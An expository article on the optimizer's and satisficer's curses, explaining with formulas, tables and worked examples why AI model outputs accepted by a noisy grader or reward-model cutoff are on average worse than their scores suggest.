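# The optimizer's curse for outputs selected by a noisy reward threshold

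## Scores, true quality and the effect of a cutoff

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of options chosen for their high estimated value to be worth less, on average, than their estimates. It occurs when someone accepts any option whose estimate passes a fixed cutoff, as well as when someone picks the highest estimate from a group. Developers of AI language models routinely use such cutoffs. A grader, which may be a person, a set of software tests or a second model, scores each output, and the developer keeps the outputs that score high enough. Even if the grader is right on average, the true quality of the kept outputs is on average lower than their scores.

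Suppose a model writes a large batch of answers, each worth exactly 70 points out of 100. The grader's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of the scores land between 65 and 75. The developer keeps every answer that scores 75 or more. About 16% of the answers pass, all because the grader overrated them by at least 5 points. Their average score is 77.6, but each is still worth 70, so the excess of 7.6 points is entirely due to random grader error.

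The terms below keep the same meaning throughout. The reward model in the first row is a model trained to predict how people would rate an output.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score (s) | The number a grader, reward model or test gives an output; selection acts on this number | Scattered around 70 |
| True quality (q) | What the score is supposed to measure, known only through better and costlier evaluation | 70 for every answer |
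| Noise | Score minus true quality; σ stands for its standard deviation over all outputs | Average 0, σ = 5 |
| Cutoff (c), or threshold | The score an output must reach for acceptance | 75 |
| Acceptance rate | The share of outputs that reach the cutoff | 16% |
| Shortfall | Score minus true quality for an accepted output, or the average of this over accepted outputs | 7.6 on average |
| False pass | An accepted output whose true quality is below the cutoff, or which is in fact wrong | Every accepted answer |

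A false pass can have a smaller shortfall than a deserved pass. For example, an answer worth 80 that scores 90 deserved to pass despite its shortfall of 10 points, while an answer worth 74 that scores 75 is a false pass with a shortfall of 1 point.

True quality is the hardest of these ideas to define. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) treats the true value of an option as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. It compares a $50,000 consulting study with a full calculation that might cost millions. For a model's output, the more thorough evaluation might be a panel of experts or a much larger set of tests.

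Cutoffs select model outputs in at least three settings. Developers filter training data by scoring a large pool of text and training only on the text that scores above a cutoff. A system that resamples draws answers to the same question until one passes a check, then returns that answer. Developers (or an automated agent) trying to improve a prompt, a program or a model score each proposed change and accept it if it beats the current version. In the last case, the cutoff is the current version's noisy score, and it rises with each accepted change.

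### Why the errors no longer cancel

Across all answers with a true quality of 70, the scoring errors average zero. The 16% that pass the cutoff have an average error of +7.6 points, and the 84% that fail have an average error of −1.4 points, so the two groups cancel when weighted by size. Rejecting the second group leaves only answers whose scores are too high on average.

In practice outputs differ in quality, so a high score partly reflects true quality. Suppose half the outputs in a pool have a true quality of 70 and half have a true quality of 80, and the grader errs by +5 or −5 points with equal probability. Four results are equally common: a 70 that scores 65, a 70 that scores 75, an 80 that scores 75 and an 80 that scores 85. With the cutoff at 75, only the outputs that score 65 fail. Selection raises the average true quality from 75 in the pool to 76.7 among the accepted outputs.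 But the accepted outputs have an average score of 78.3, which is 1.7 points above their average true quality, and one in three is a false pass, a 70 that scored 75.

The same result holds with other numbers and with errors that don't follow a bell curve. An output of true quality q passes only if its error is at least c − q. Removing the lowest errors from a set that averages zero leaves a positive average. This happens at every level of quality where the cutoff rejects anything, so the average error in the accepted pool as a whole is also positive.

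The errors have to average zero at each level of quality, not just over the pool. A grader that scores good outputs somewhat too low and bad outputs somewhat too high can have errors that average zero overall, but if it compresses the scores by the right amount, there is no shortfall. Bayesian corrections use this effect by pulling each score towards the average.

Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, explained the effect through a second measurement. A project can measure high because it is good or because the error was positive, and a high reading makes both more probable. If someone measured the project again with an independent error, the second reading would most likely be lower. It would still tend to be above the average for all projects, since the first reading was high partly because of the project's quality.

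Selecting by score can still be the right decision. *The optimizer's curse*, a July 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that the decision maker may be choosing as well as the information allows, and that the error is in the naive estimate of what those choices are worth. A developer who keeps the answers above 75 is wrong only to report that they are worth 77.6.

### From investment projects to a named curse

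Economists first noticed the effect in company budgets. Brown noted in 1974, as Rasmusen recounts, that measurements of adopted investment projects will look overoptimistic because firms do not adopt the projects that measured low. In 1984, Harrison and March, writing on management, called the difference between the actual and estimated results of a decision "postdecision surprise". On average, the actual result is worse than the estimate. Two decades later, Smith and Winkler found that the idea was still little known among professional decision analysts, and they named it the optimizer's curse.

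The simplest example in "The Optimizer's Curse" has three options, each with a true value of zero. Each gets an unbiased estimate drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and the option with the highest estimate is chosen. Because that option is worth zero, the expected disappointment equals the average of the highest estimate, which is 0.85 standard deviations. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. A cutoff one standard deviation above true quality inflates an accepted score by about as much as picking the best of ten. In the opening example, that inflation averages 7.6 points, or 1.53 standard deviations of the grader's error.

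Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any number of options with unbiased estimates. The proof compares the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, with the option that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is at most the best option's true value. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value.

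Expected disappointment is largest when the options have equal true values, since even a perfect analysis could not tell them apart. It shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 after a reader pointed out a fault in their simulation. With the three true values spaced one standard deviation apart, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22, and with a spacing of two it is 0.21 instead of 0.05. At a spacing of one, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the estimate for the chosen option is still too high on average.

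Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, later named the threshold version and defined it as the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. ("Satisficing" is the economist's word for taking what is good enough.) The idea had appeared earlier in Rasmusen's example of a manager who adopts a new policy only when its estimate exceeds a threshold, and who does best to set that threshold above the known value of the current policy. Marks called the satisficer's curse the most general of the family. That seems right, because picking the highest estimate means accepting an option whose estimate exceeds a threshold set by its best rival's estimate. The threshold doesn't seem to need to be positive, since any cutoff that rejects something produces the effect.

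A fixed cutoff still differs in practice from picking the highest-scoring output. When a system picks the highest scorer, the expected shortfall of true quality below score grows with the number of candidates. With a fixed cutoff, and outputs that all come from the same distribution, the expected shortfall of an accepted output is the same however many outputs the system examines. Smith and Winkler observe that disappointment falls when the errors of the options move together, because an error common to all of them cannot favour one over another. A fixed cutoff gives no such protection. If a grader is lenient one day and harsh the next, more outputs pass on the lenient day, so lenient scores are overrepresented in the accepted pool.

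The winner's curse is the best known of these related effects, and people often use its name loosely for all of them. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three Atlantic Richfield engineers who wrote in 1971 about companies bidding for oil leases. A tract of land is worth the same to every bidder, each bidder has an unbiased but noisy estimate of its value, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. That company may lose money or merely earn less than it expected, and only the second outcome corresponds to a shortfall. In an auction, many rivals estimate the value of one object, and a sensible bidder allows for the number of rivals. The optimizer's and satisficer's curses can arise with just one decision maker using one noisy measure.

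In an auction experiment that Thaler describes, Bazerman and Samuelson sold jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students in 48 auctions. The students' guesses of the value averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Selecting the highest bid more than offset the students' strong tendency to guess low. Similarly, a grader that is too strict on average could still overstate the quality of the outputs it passes.

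People who see only the accepted cases tend to attribute overestimates to something other than selection. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey of finance officers at large American firms, in which 80% felt that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high; 37% attributed this to intent and 36% to inexperience. Selection alone would produce the same pattern even if the forecasters were honest and competent. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers were overoptimistic about the options they chose, a pattern consistent with a failure to see how error and choice are linked. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions published over a decade in the journal *Management Science*, and all but two evaluated their policies with a method prone to this kind of optimism.

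Misreading the shortfall can also make it worse. *Naive Calibration* (2022) models an entrepreneur who compares estimated with actual returns but has data only on the projects that went ahead. The estimates look biased in this data, even though they are unbiased across all projects. The entrepreneur responds by raising the acceptance threshold, which increases the apparent bias and leads the entrepreneur to raise the threshold again.

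### Two ways a high score can mislead

So far, the grader has made the same kind of errors on all outputs, and a high score has misled only by chance. A score can also mislead because the highest-scoring outputs differ from those used to check the grader. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish these cases in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant start from this section's setting, in which a decision maker accepts anything that scores at least c on an imperfect measure.

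*Regressional Goodhart* is the loss that arises because selecting on a noisy score also selects for favourable noise. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, equate it with the optimizer's curse and give the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the team gets better players than it would at random, but their ability will be less exceptional than their height. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this loss as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

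*Extremal Goodhart* is the loss that arises because the relation between score and quality changes at extreme scores. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who learned on ordinary days how much damage goes with each reading would then badly underestimate the damage from a storm. With a grader of model outputs, the worry is usually the opposite error, that some odd kind of output earns a very high score it does not deserve.

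Manheim and Garrabrant's other two categories involve more than selection. In causal Goodhart, somebody intervenes on the measure without affecting the goal, and in adversarial Goodhart, another agent games the measure. The categories can be hard to tell apart in data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting on its scores then yields answers that are longer but not better. According to the paper, this should look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments.

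*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to including ordinary noise under Goodhart's law, arguing that the regressional kind does not resemble what the original law was about and that a definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad. The objection has some force, because under regressional Goodhart the relation between score and quality is the same after selection as before, and anyone who knows it can predict the shortfall. Under extremal Goodhart the relation itself changes, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that there may be no sign of trouble while selection is still weak. Careful re-grading of ordinary outputs would show how noisy a grader is, but it could miss this kind of failure entirely.

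Anyone who relies on a cutoff needs to know how large the shortfall is, where it falls among the accepted outputs, and what removes it. Ordinary noise comes first because the size of the shortfall is then determined by two things a developer can estimate, how noisy the scores are and how high the cutoff is.

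## How noise and the cutoff set the average shortfall

The simplest model that gives the shortfall a definite size assumes that quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the standard bell curves. True quality q has mean m and standard deviation τ. The grader adds noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent of quality, so that s = q + noise. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores follow a bell curve too, with mean m and standard deviation S = √(τ² + σ²). The reliability r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality:

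r = τ² / S²

The running example has m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, so one point is one standard deviation of true quality, and quality and noise contribute equally to the scores. Then S = √2, about 1.41, and r = 0.5. The cutoff is also √2, which is one standard deviation of the scores above their average, and 16% of outputs reach it.

### Expected quality at a given score

Among all outputs that have the same score s, the average quality is

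E[q | s] = m + r(s − m)

To derive this, we split an output's quality into a part proportional to its score's deviation from the mean and a remainder: q − m = r(s − m) + remainder. The covariance of quality and score is τ², because the noise is independent of quality, and the variance of the score is S². Since r = τ²/S², the term r(s − m) also has covariance τ² with the score, so the remainder has zero covariance with it. The remainder and the score are jointly normal, so zero covariance means they are independent. The remainder therefore averages zero at every score, which gives the identity above. In the running example, outputs that score 2 have an average quality of 1, and the other point is, on average, noise.

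*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses this identity as its formal statement of regressional Goodhart. Selection pressure divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances, not their standard deviations. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of quality, quality accounts for a fifth of a high score's excess over the average. The paper proves that, when quality is normal, the identity is exact for normal noise and approximately right for noise that stays within a narrow band. Since r is positive, expected quality rises steadily with the score, so noise of this kind can waste selection effort but cannot make higher-scoring outputs worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

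An unbiased grader is wrong on average at almost every score. Its error averages zero among all outputs of a given quality, but (1 − r)(s − m) among all outputs with a given score. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) compare these two averages in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, which applies the same normal model to published medical findings. The averages differ because outputs with the same score vary in quality. When the score is above average, outputs somewhat worse than the score are more common than outputs somewhat better, so more of the outputs with that score are overrated than underrated.

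### The average over accepted outputs

The identity is linear, so it also holds for averages. The average quality of the accepted outputs is m plus r times the amount by which their average score exceeds m. The only remaining unknown is the average accepted score.

First express the cutoff in standard deviations of the scores, as k = (c − m)/S. Then the accepted scores lie on average λ(k) standard deviations above m, where

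λ(k) = (height of the standard normal curve at k) / (area under the curve above k)

The average of z above k is the integral of z times the height of the standard normal curve from k upwards, divided by the area under the curve above k. The curve's slope at z is −z times its height, so the integral equals the curve's net drop from k upwards. Since the curve falls towards zero, that drop equals its height at k.

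λ(k) is how far the average accepted score lies above the average of all scores, in standard deviations. It is 0.80 when the cutoff is at the average, and 1.53, 2.37 and 3.28 when the cutoff is one, two and three standard deviations above it. λ(k) always exceeds k, since every accepted score is at least k. But the margin over k shrinks from 0.80 to 0.53, 0.37 and 0.28 as the cutoff rises, because the curve falls proportionally faster further out and the accepted scores cluster closer to the cutoff.

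The averages for accepted outputs follow:

| Average over accepted outputs | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | m + Sλ(k) | 2.16 |
| True quality | m + rSλ(k) | 1.08 |
| Shortfall | (1 − r)Sλ(k) | 1.08 |

The average score of accepted outputs is Sλ(k) higher than the average for all outputs. A share r of that difference is real, and the remaining 1 − r is noise. Moving the cutoff changes the size of the difference but not these shares.

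The batch of answers all worth 70 points is the special case τ = 0, in which reliability is zero and the whole advantage is noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a more harmful example of the same case. Suppose a proposed change makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement noise, and the developer accepts any change that measures as an improvement. The change passes 16% of the time. When it passes, the measurement overstates its effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the developer records an average gain of about half a standard deviation.

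Hu and Tang also point out that the quality formula has long been known in genetics as the breeder's equation. A breeder who selects parents for a measured trait can expect the next generation to improve by the parents' advantage over the herd multiplied by the trait's heritability. Heritability corresponds to reliability in the quality formula.

### Accepted outputs can average below the cutoff

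In the running example, the cutoff is 1.41, but the accepted outputs have an average quality of 1.08. A developer who chose 1.41 as the minimum acceptable quality would get outputs that are worse than that on average, even though every one scored at least 1.41.

This happens when m + rSλ(k) is less than c. The cutoff can be written as m + kS, so subtracting m from both sides and dividing by Sλ(k) gives the condition

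r < k/λ(k)

When the cutoff is one standard deviation above the average score, the right-hand side is 0.66, so the running example's reliability of 0.5 is too low. The right-hand side is 0.84 at two standard deviations and 0.91 at three, so a grader with a reliability of 0.8 is good enough only for the lowest of these cutoffs. The right-hand side approaches 1 as the cutoff rises, so with any imperfect grader, the accepted outputs average less than the cutoff once the cutoff is high enough. This cannot happen when the cutoff is at or below the average score, because the right-hand side is then zero or negative.

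### More noise and a higher cutoff

The first three rows of the table vary only the noise in the running example, and the last three vary only the cutoff. The original example appears in both groups.

| Noise (σ) | Cutoff (c) | Acceptance rate | Mean score | Mean quality | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 10% | 1.95 | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 16% | 2.16 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 26% | 2.77 | 0.55 | 2.22 |
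| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 16% | 2.16 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.3% | 3.36 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

With more noise, more outputs pass and their average score rises, but their average quality falls. Someone who compared three graders by the average score of the outputs they passed would choose the noisiest one. Averaging four independent gradings of each output halves the noise. In the top row, halving the noise from 1 to 0.5 cuts the shortfall by almost two-thirds and raises the mean quality of accepted outputs from 1.08 to 1.56.

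Raising the cutoff also increases the shortfall, but here the accepted outputs get better. Between a cutoff of 0 and one of 2.83, the shortfall and mean quality both triple. The two are equal in every row because r is 0.5, which splits the advantage evenly between them. A larger shortfall is therefore not in itself a reason to lower the cutoff again, since the outputs have still improved, though by less than their scores suggest. The drawback of a higher cutoff is that more outputs are discarded. At 2.83, the developer must examine about 44 outputs for each one accepted, compared with two at a cutoff of 0.

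The size of the shortfall is not enough to judge whether selection is working well. The shortfall can grow because the grader became noisier, which lowers the mean quality of the selected outputs, or because the cutoff became stricter, which raises it.

A journal that publishes only significant results is also applying a cutoff to noisy estimates. Van Zwet and Cator prove that, for an effect of a given true size, overestimation grows with both the noise and the threshold, where the threshold is a multiple of the noise, as in a significance test. They warn that a recent proposal to require stronger evidence for significance could backfire by making published effects more exaggerated. The exaggeration would grow, but in their own normal model the true effects behind published results would also be larger on average, so the exaggeration alone isn't enough to decide whether the stricter standard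 is a mistake.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), on the online experiments that technology companies use to decide which product changes to launch, describes the bias as typically scaling directly with both the noise and the decision threshold. In the normal model, the shortfall grows less than proportionally with the cutoff. For example, doubling the cutoff from 1.41 to 2.83 raises the shortfall by 56%. Raising the cutoff by one point adds less than 1 − r points to the shortfall and less than r points to mean quality, and both increments approach those limits as the cutoff rises.

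### Fixed cutoffs and fixed acceptance rates

Raising the noise while the cutoff stays fixed changes both which outputs pass and how many. A developer who instead keeps a fixed share of outputs, such as the best-scoring 16%, has to move the cutoff as the spread of the scores changes. With σ at 0.5, 1 and 2, the necessary cutoffs are 1.12, 1.41 and 2.24. Mean quality is then 1.36, 1.08 and 0.68, and the shortfall is 0.34, 1.08 and 2.73. At the highest noise level, this rule is stricter than the fixed cutoff, so both the mean quality (0.68 against 0.55) and the shortfall are larger.

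At a fixed acceptance rate, λ(k) is constant and mean quality is m + τ√r λ(k). A perfect grader with the same acceptance rate would achieve m + τλ(k), so an imperfect one achieves a fraction √r of the possible improvement. That fraction is 71% at a reliability of 0.5 and 45% at a reliability of 0.2. A quite unreliable grader can therefore be useful for choosing outputs even when its scores are nearly useless for estimating how good those outputs are.

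When the acceptance rate is fixed, reducing a grader's noise never lowers the average quality of accepted outputs. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove this for any joint distribution of quality and noise, provided only the scale of the noise changes. They also prove that reducing the noise never lowers the share of accepted outputs that exceed any given standard of quality.

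That guarantee fails with a fixed cutoff. If noise and quality are independent and normal, Lu and Smits show that adding some noise raises the mean quality of accepted outputs whenever a noise-free grader would accept more than about 80% of them. Without noise, for example, a cutoff of −1.64 in the running example rejects the worst 5% of outputs and leaves a mean quality of 0.11. With σ at about 1.7, the same cutoff rejects 20%, and mean quality rises to 0.18. Noise spreads out the scores, so more fall below the cutoff, and the additional rejected outputs are on balance worse than the ones that remain.

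This is not a good reason to use a noisy grader, because many of the newly rejected outputs were good enough to keep. Lu and Smits measure the loss by adding up how far the quality of each wrongly accepted or rejected output was from the cutoff, and they prove that this loss never falls as noise increases. In the example, it rises from zero to about 0.21 points per output examined, while the shortfall rises from zero to 0.51. The developer could have achieved a higher mean quality with a smaller loss by keeping the precise grader and raising the cutoff. The result is mainly a warning against judging a filter by the average quality of what it lets through, and it applies to lenient filters, such as those meant only to remove the worst text from a training set.

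### Keeping the top sixteenth or the best of 16

A developer who can afford to keep one output in 16 has two obvious ways to do it. One is to set a cutoff that a sixteenth of all outputs reach. The other is to generate outputs in groups of 16 and keep the highest scorer from each group, a method known as best-of-n sampling. The formula for best-of-n has the same form as before, with λ(k) replaced by the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

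average shortfall = (1 − r)Sκₙ

Hu and Tang give κₙ as about 1.77 for 16 draws. For a cutoff that accepts the top sixteenth of outputs, λ is about 1.97. In the running example, outputs that pass this cutoff therefore average 1.39 in both quality and shortfall, and best-of-16 outputs average 1.25 in both.

Best-of-16 selects less strongly than a cutoff at the top sixteenth because it must take exactly one output from every group. About 36% of groups contain no output in the top sixteenth, but the method still returns one from each. Other groups contain two or more, and it discards all but one. The difference narrows as selection becomes stricter. The multipliers are 3.37 for the top thousandth and 3.24 for the best of 1,000.

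The comparison assumes that all outputs are interchangeable. If each group of outputs answers a different question, a developer usually needs an answer to every question, but a common cutoff would tend to keep several answers to easy questions and none to hard ones.

Errors shared by all outputs in a group reduce the shortfall of best-of-n but not that of a fixed cutoff applied across many groups. If half of the noise variance in the running example is shared within each group of 16, the shortfall of best-of-16 drops from 1.25 to 0.72, while that of the cutoff stays at 1.39.

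*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) considers rounds that measure each of K candidates on a set of 48 tasks and keep the one with the best score. It proves that the expected overstatement is at most s√(2 ln K), where s is a measure of the noise that equals its standard deviation if the noise is normal. If the noise has tails at least as thin as a normal distribution's, the bound holds whatever the candidates' true values, so developers can use it without knowing how quality is distributed.

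In that paper, a single measurement has a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. With four candidates, the bound would be 3.8 points, or 1.9 if each candidate's score were the average of four measurements. The bound is loose for small groups. With single measurements, four equally good candidates with independent normal noise would give an average overstatement of only 2.4 points. As Hu and Tang note, √(2 ln K) approximates the expected maximum well only when K is large.

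### Adding a constant grader bias

So far we have assumed that the grader is right on average. If it instead scores every output b points too high, the effect on the shortfall depends on the selection rule.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, separate the overestimate into a systematic part, which would remain if nobody selected anything, and a part due to selection. When a decision maker takes the highest estimate, a constant bias doesn't change the ranking, so it increases the expected overestimate by exactly the size of the bias. In their illustration, every option is worth zero, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the estimates are 0.5 too high. The expected overestimate is 0.5 with one option, all of it systematic, and rises to 2.04 with ten options, three-quarters of it due to selection.

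They then estimated the two parts from 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. They attributed only about 24% of the $2.77 billion in cost overruns to systematic bias. This split depends on their statistical model, because nobody can observe what the rejected alternatives would have cost. Still, the result suggests that correcting a constant bias can leave most of the overestimate uncorrected.

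A constant bias works differently with a fixed cutoff, because it also changes which outputs pass. Adding b to every score has the same effect on acceptance as lowering the cutoff by b, so the shortfall becomes

b + (1 − r)Sλ((c − b − m)/S)

In the running example, a grader that is 0.5 points too generous accepts 26% of outputs instead of 16%. The bias effectively lowers the cutoff, which reduces the selection part of the shortfall from 1.08 to 0.88. Adding the 0.5-point bias brings the total shortfall to 1.38, only 0.3 points more than with an unbiased grader. But the mean quality of accepted outputs drops from 1.08 to 0.88, and a developer who looked only at the shortfall would miss that.

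Harsh grading does not easily cancel the selection effect. A grader that scores every output 0.5 points too low still overrates the outputs it accepts by 0.78 on average. To cancel the effect, it would have to score outputs about 1.9 points too low, and then only about 1% would pass. A developer who knows the constant bias can subtract it from every score, which restores the original model and its average shortfall of 1.08.

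### Which assumptions carry the result

The most important assumption is that expected quality is a linear function of the score. If this holds, the average shortfall is (1 − r) times the difference you get by subtracting the mean of all scores from the mean accepted score. After scoring, a developer can calculate both means from the scores, so λ is unnecessary and the scores need not be normally distributed. Predicting the shortfall for a cutoff that nobody has tried yet does require the normal distribution.

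The developer also needs r, which under the model can be estimated without knowing true quality by grading the same outputs twice. If the two gradings have equally large noise and their errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of scores is τ²/S², which is r. If the errors are shared, as when a confident tone inflates an output's score both times, the correlation is higher than r. The developer then overestimates r and predicts too small a shortfall.

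The shortfall also depends on whether the noise is independent of quality. Lu and Smits give formulas for normal noise that has a correlation ρ with quality. The slope r in the identity becomes (τ² + ρτσ)/S², where S is now √(τ² + 2ρτσ + σ²). If τ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, the slope is exactly 1 and there is no shortfall at any cutoff. This is the grader described earlier, which compresses its scores by exactly the right amount. With the same τ and σ, a positive correlation increases the shortfall, as when a grader is too enthusiastic about good outputs and too severe on bad ones. At ρ = 0.5 the slope is 0.71, compared with 0.8 for independent noise.

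Using a single σ for all outputs is another simplification. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) models a reward model's scores as true usefulness plus normal noise, with a different amount of noise for each prompt. If half the prompts have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 2, with the other numbers as in the running example, the high-noise prompts supply 72% of the accepted outputs and the average shortfall is 1.70. The formula gives a similar value, 1.64, when applied with the average noise variance. But the average shortfall of accepted outputs is 0.39 on the low-noise prompts and 2.22 on the high-noise ones.

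The evidence that normal curves describe real reward models is encouraging but indirect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger gold reward model. They worked out how much selection should raise true quality if it amounts to choosing among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons. The predicted gain grows with the square root of either the strength of selection or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold reward they measured. Other distributions with similarly thin tails could produce much the same growth, so the fit doesn't establish that the curves are exactly normal.

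Hu and Tang checked the split between quality and noise more directly, in experiments where language models rewrote their own instructions. They compared the measured advantage of the best rewrite with its advantage on separate test items. Across nine settings, the share of the advantage that was real differed from the normal model's prediction by 0.064 on average, on a scale where 1 means all of it was real. The model overstated reliability where the true effects of the rewrites were heavy-tailed. That error is tolerable for a moderate cutoff, but a very high cutoff depends on the far tail of the distribution, where there is little data to check the model. If the noise is also heavy-tailed, raising the cutoff may stop improving the outputs.

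## Where above the cutoff the shortfall is largest

The averages so far mix outputs that barely passed with outputs that scored far above the cutoff. The barely passing ones seem to be the ones that needed luck, but whether they are the most overrated depends on how overrating is measured. It could be measured by the number of points by which the score exceeds true quality, by that excess as a fraction of the score, by the chance that the output is a false pass, or by the number of outputs with the problem.

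The running example, in which quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1 and the cutoff is 1.41, gives a different answer for each meaning:

| Score | Expected quality | Shortfall | Shortfall as a share of the score | Chance of a false pass | Accepted outputs scoring at least this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 (cutoff) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| 2.12 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 50% | 69% | 42% |
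| 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 3.54 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 50% | 31% | 4% |
| 4.24 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 50% | 16% | 0.9% |

The shortfall is the same share of every score, so in points it is smallest at the cutoff and largest for the highest-scoring outputs. But false passes are most likely at the cutoff, and most accepted outputs score close to it.

### Points of inflation

In the normal model, the expected shortfall, (1 − r)(s − m), increases linearly with the score, so an output that scores 2.83 had more luck, on average, than one that scores 1.41. Luck still has more effect on whether an output passes at the cutoff, because an output at 1.41 would have failed with slightly less of it, while one at 2.83 could lose all 1.41 points of its expected luck and still reach the cutoff.

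Error margins therefore become less reliable as scores rise. Suppose a developer reports each score with a margin of 1.96σ either way, which covers the true quality of 95% of all outputs. In the running example, the margin covers 96% of outputs at the cutoff, 78% at a score of 2.83, and 41% at 4.24.

The shortfall is a constant 50% of the score in the table only because the average quality of the pool is zero on that scale. On a 100-point scale with an average of 70 and a reliability of 0.5, an output that scores 75 has an expected shortfall of 2.5 points, or 3% of its score, and one that scores 90 has an expected shortfall of 10 points, or 11%.

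The relative shortfall is largest just above the cutoff when the pool average is below zero. This is common when the score is a measured improvement, because most proposed changes to a working system may make it worse. If the average change has a true effect of −1 and reliability is again 0.5, a measured gain of 4 corresponds to an expected true gain of 1.5, so 63% of the measured gain is illusory. At a measured gain of 1, the expected true gain is zero. A developer who accepts every measured improvement would also accept a measured gain of 0.5, where the expected true effect is a loss of 0.25.

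### False passes and the doubtful band

To find the chance of a false pass at a given score, we need the spread of quality around its expected value as well as the expected value itself. Quality among outputs that score s is normal with mean m + r(s − m). Its variance is what remains of τ² after subtracting the part that the score explains, rτ², so its standard deviation is τ√(1 − r). Writing Φ(x) for the area under the standard normal curve below x, the chance that quality is below the cutoff is

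P(q < c | s) = Φ( (c − m − r(s − m)) / (τ√(1 − r)) )

For an output that scores exactly at the cutoff, the probability of a false pass simplifies to Φ(kσ/τ), where k is the height of the cutoff in standard deviations of the scores. In the running example, k and σ/τ both equal 1, so the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. Raising the cutoff to 2.83 makes k equal 2 and raises the probability to 98%.

The chance falls as the score rises, and it reaches one half where expected quality equals the cutoff. Setting m + r(s − m) equal to c gives

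s = m + (c − m)/r

An accepted output with a score between c and this value is more likely than not to be a false pass. In the running example, this band runs from 1.41 to 2.83. Its width is (c − m)σ²/τ², so it widens in proportion to both the noise variance and the height of the cutoff above the average. If the cutoff is at or below the average, there is no such band, although outputs that score right at the cutoff are still the most likely to be false passes.

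The band also applies to measured improvements. If the average true effect is −1, the reliability is 0.5 and the cutoff is zero, the band runs from 0 to 1. A change with a measured gain in that range is more likely to hurt than help.

Most accepted outputs can fall inside the band, because accepted scores cluster near the cutoff. In the running example, the band holds 86% of accepted outputs and 92% of false passes. False passes make up 67% of all accepted outputs. Halving the noise to 0.5 shrinks the band to between 1.41 and 1.77, which holds about 45% of accepted outputs. Doubling the noise to 2 extends the band up to 7.07, where it holds almost every accepted output. A developer could raise the cutoff to the top of the band, but in the running example that would discard 86% of the outputs that used to pass.

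False passes at the cutoff are also worse than those higher up. They average 0.91 points below the required quality, compared with 0.56 points for false passes that score 2.83. Each output in the band has a smaller expected shortfall than the outputs above it, but the band contains so many outputs that it accounts for 78% of the total shortfall. Someone re-grading a limited number of accepted outputs would find the most mistakes by starting just above the cutoff, but would have to start at the top to measure how much the highest scores overstate quality.

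### Tweedie's formula

The straight-line shortfall depends on quality having a normal distribution. A more general result needs only normal noise with the same σ for every output. If f(s) is the density of scores, meaning the height of their distribution at s, then

shortfall at s = −σ² × (slope of log f at s)

This is Tweedie's formula, which Robbins first reported in 1956. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (Efron, 2011) examines it as a way to correct the upward bias in the largest estimates in a group.

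The formula follows from differentiating the density f(s), which is the sum, over all possible qualities q, of the density of outputs with that quality times the height of the noise curve at s − q. The slope of a normal noise curve at s − q is its height times −(s − q)/σ², so differentiating f multiplies each term by −(s − q)/σ². Dividing the result by f(s) gives the average of −(s − q)/σ² over the outputs that score s, which is minus their average shortfall divided by σ². The slope of f divided by f is also the slope of log f, so the average shortfall at s is −σ² times the slope of log f at s.

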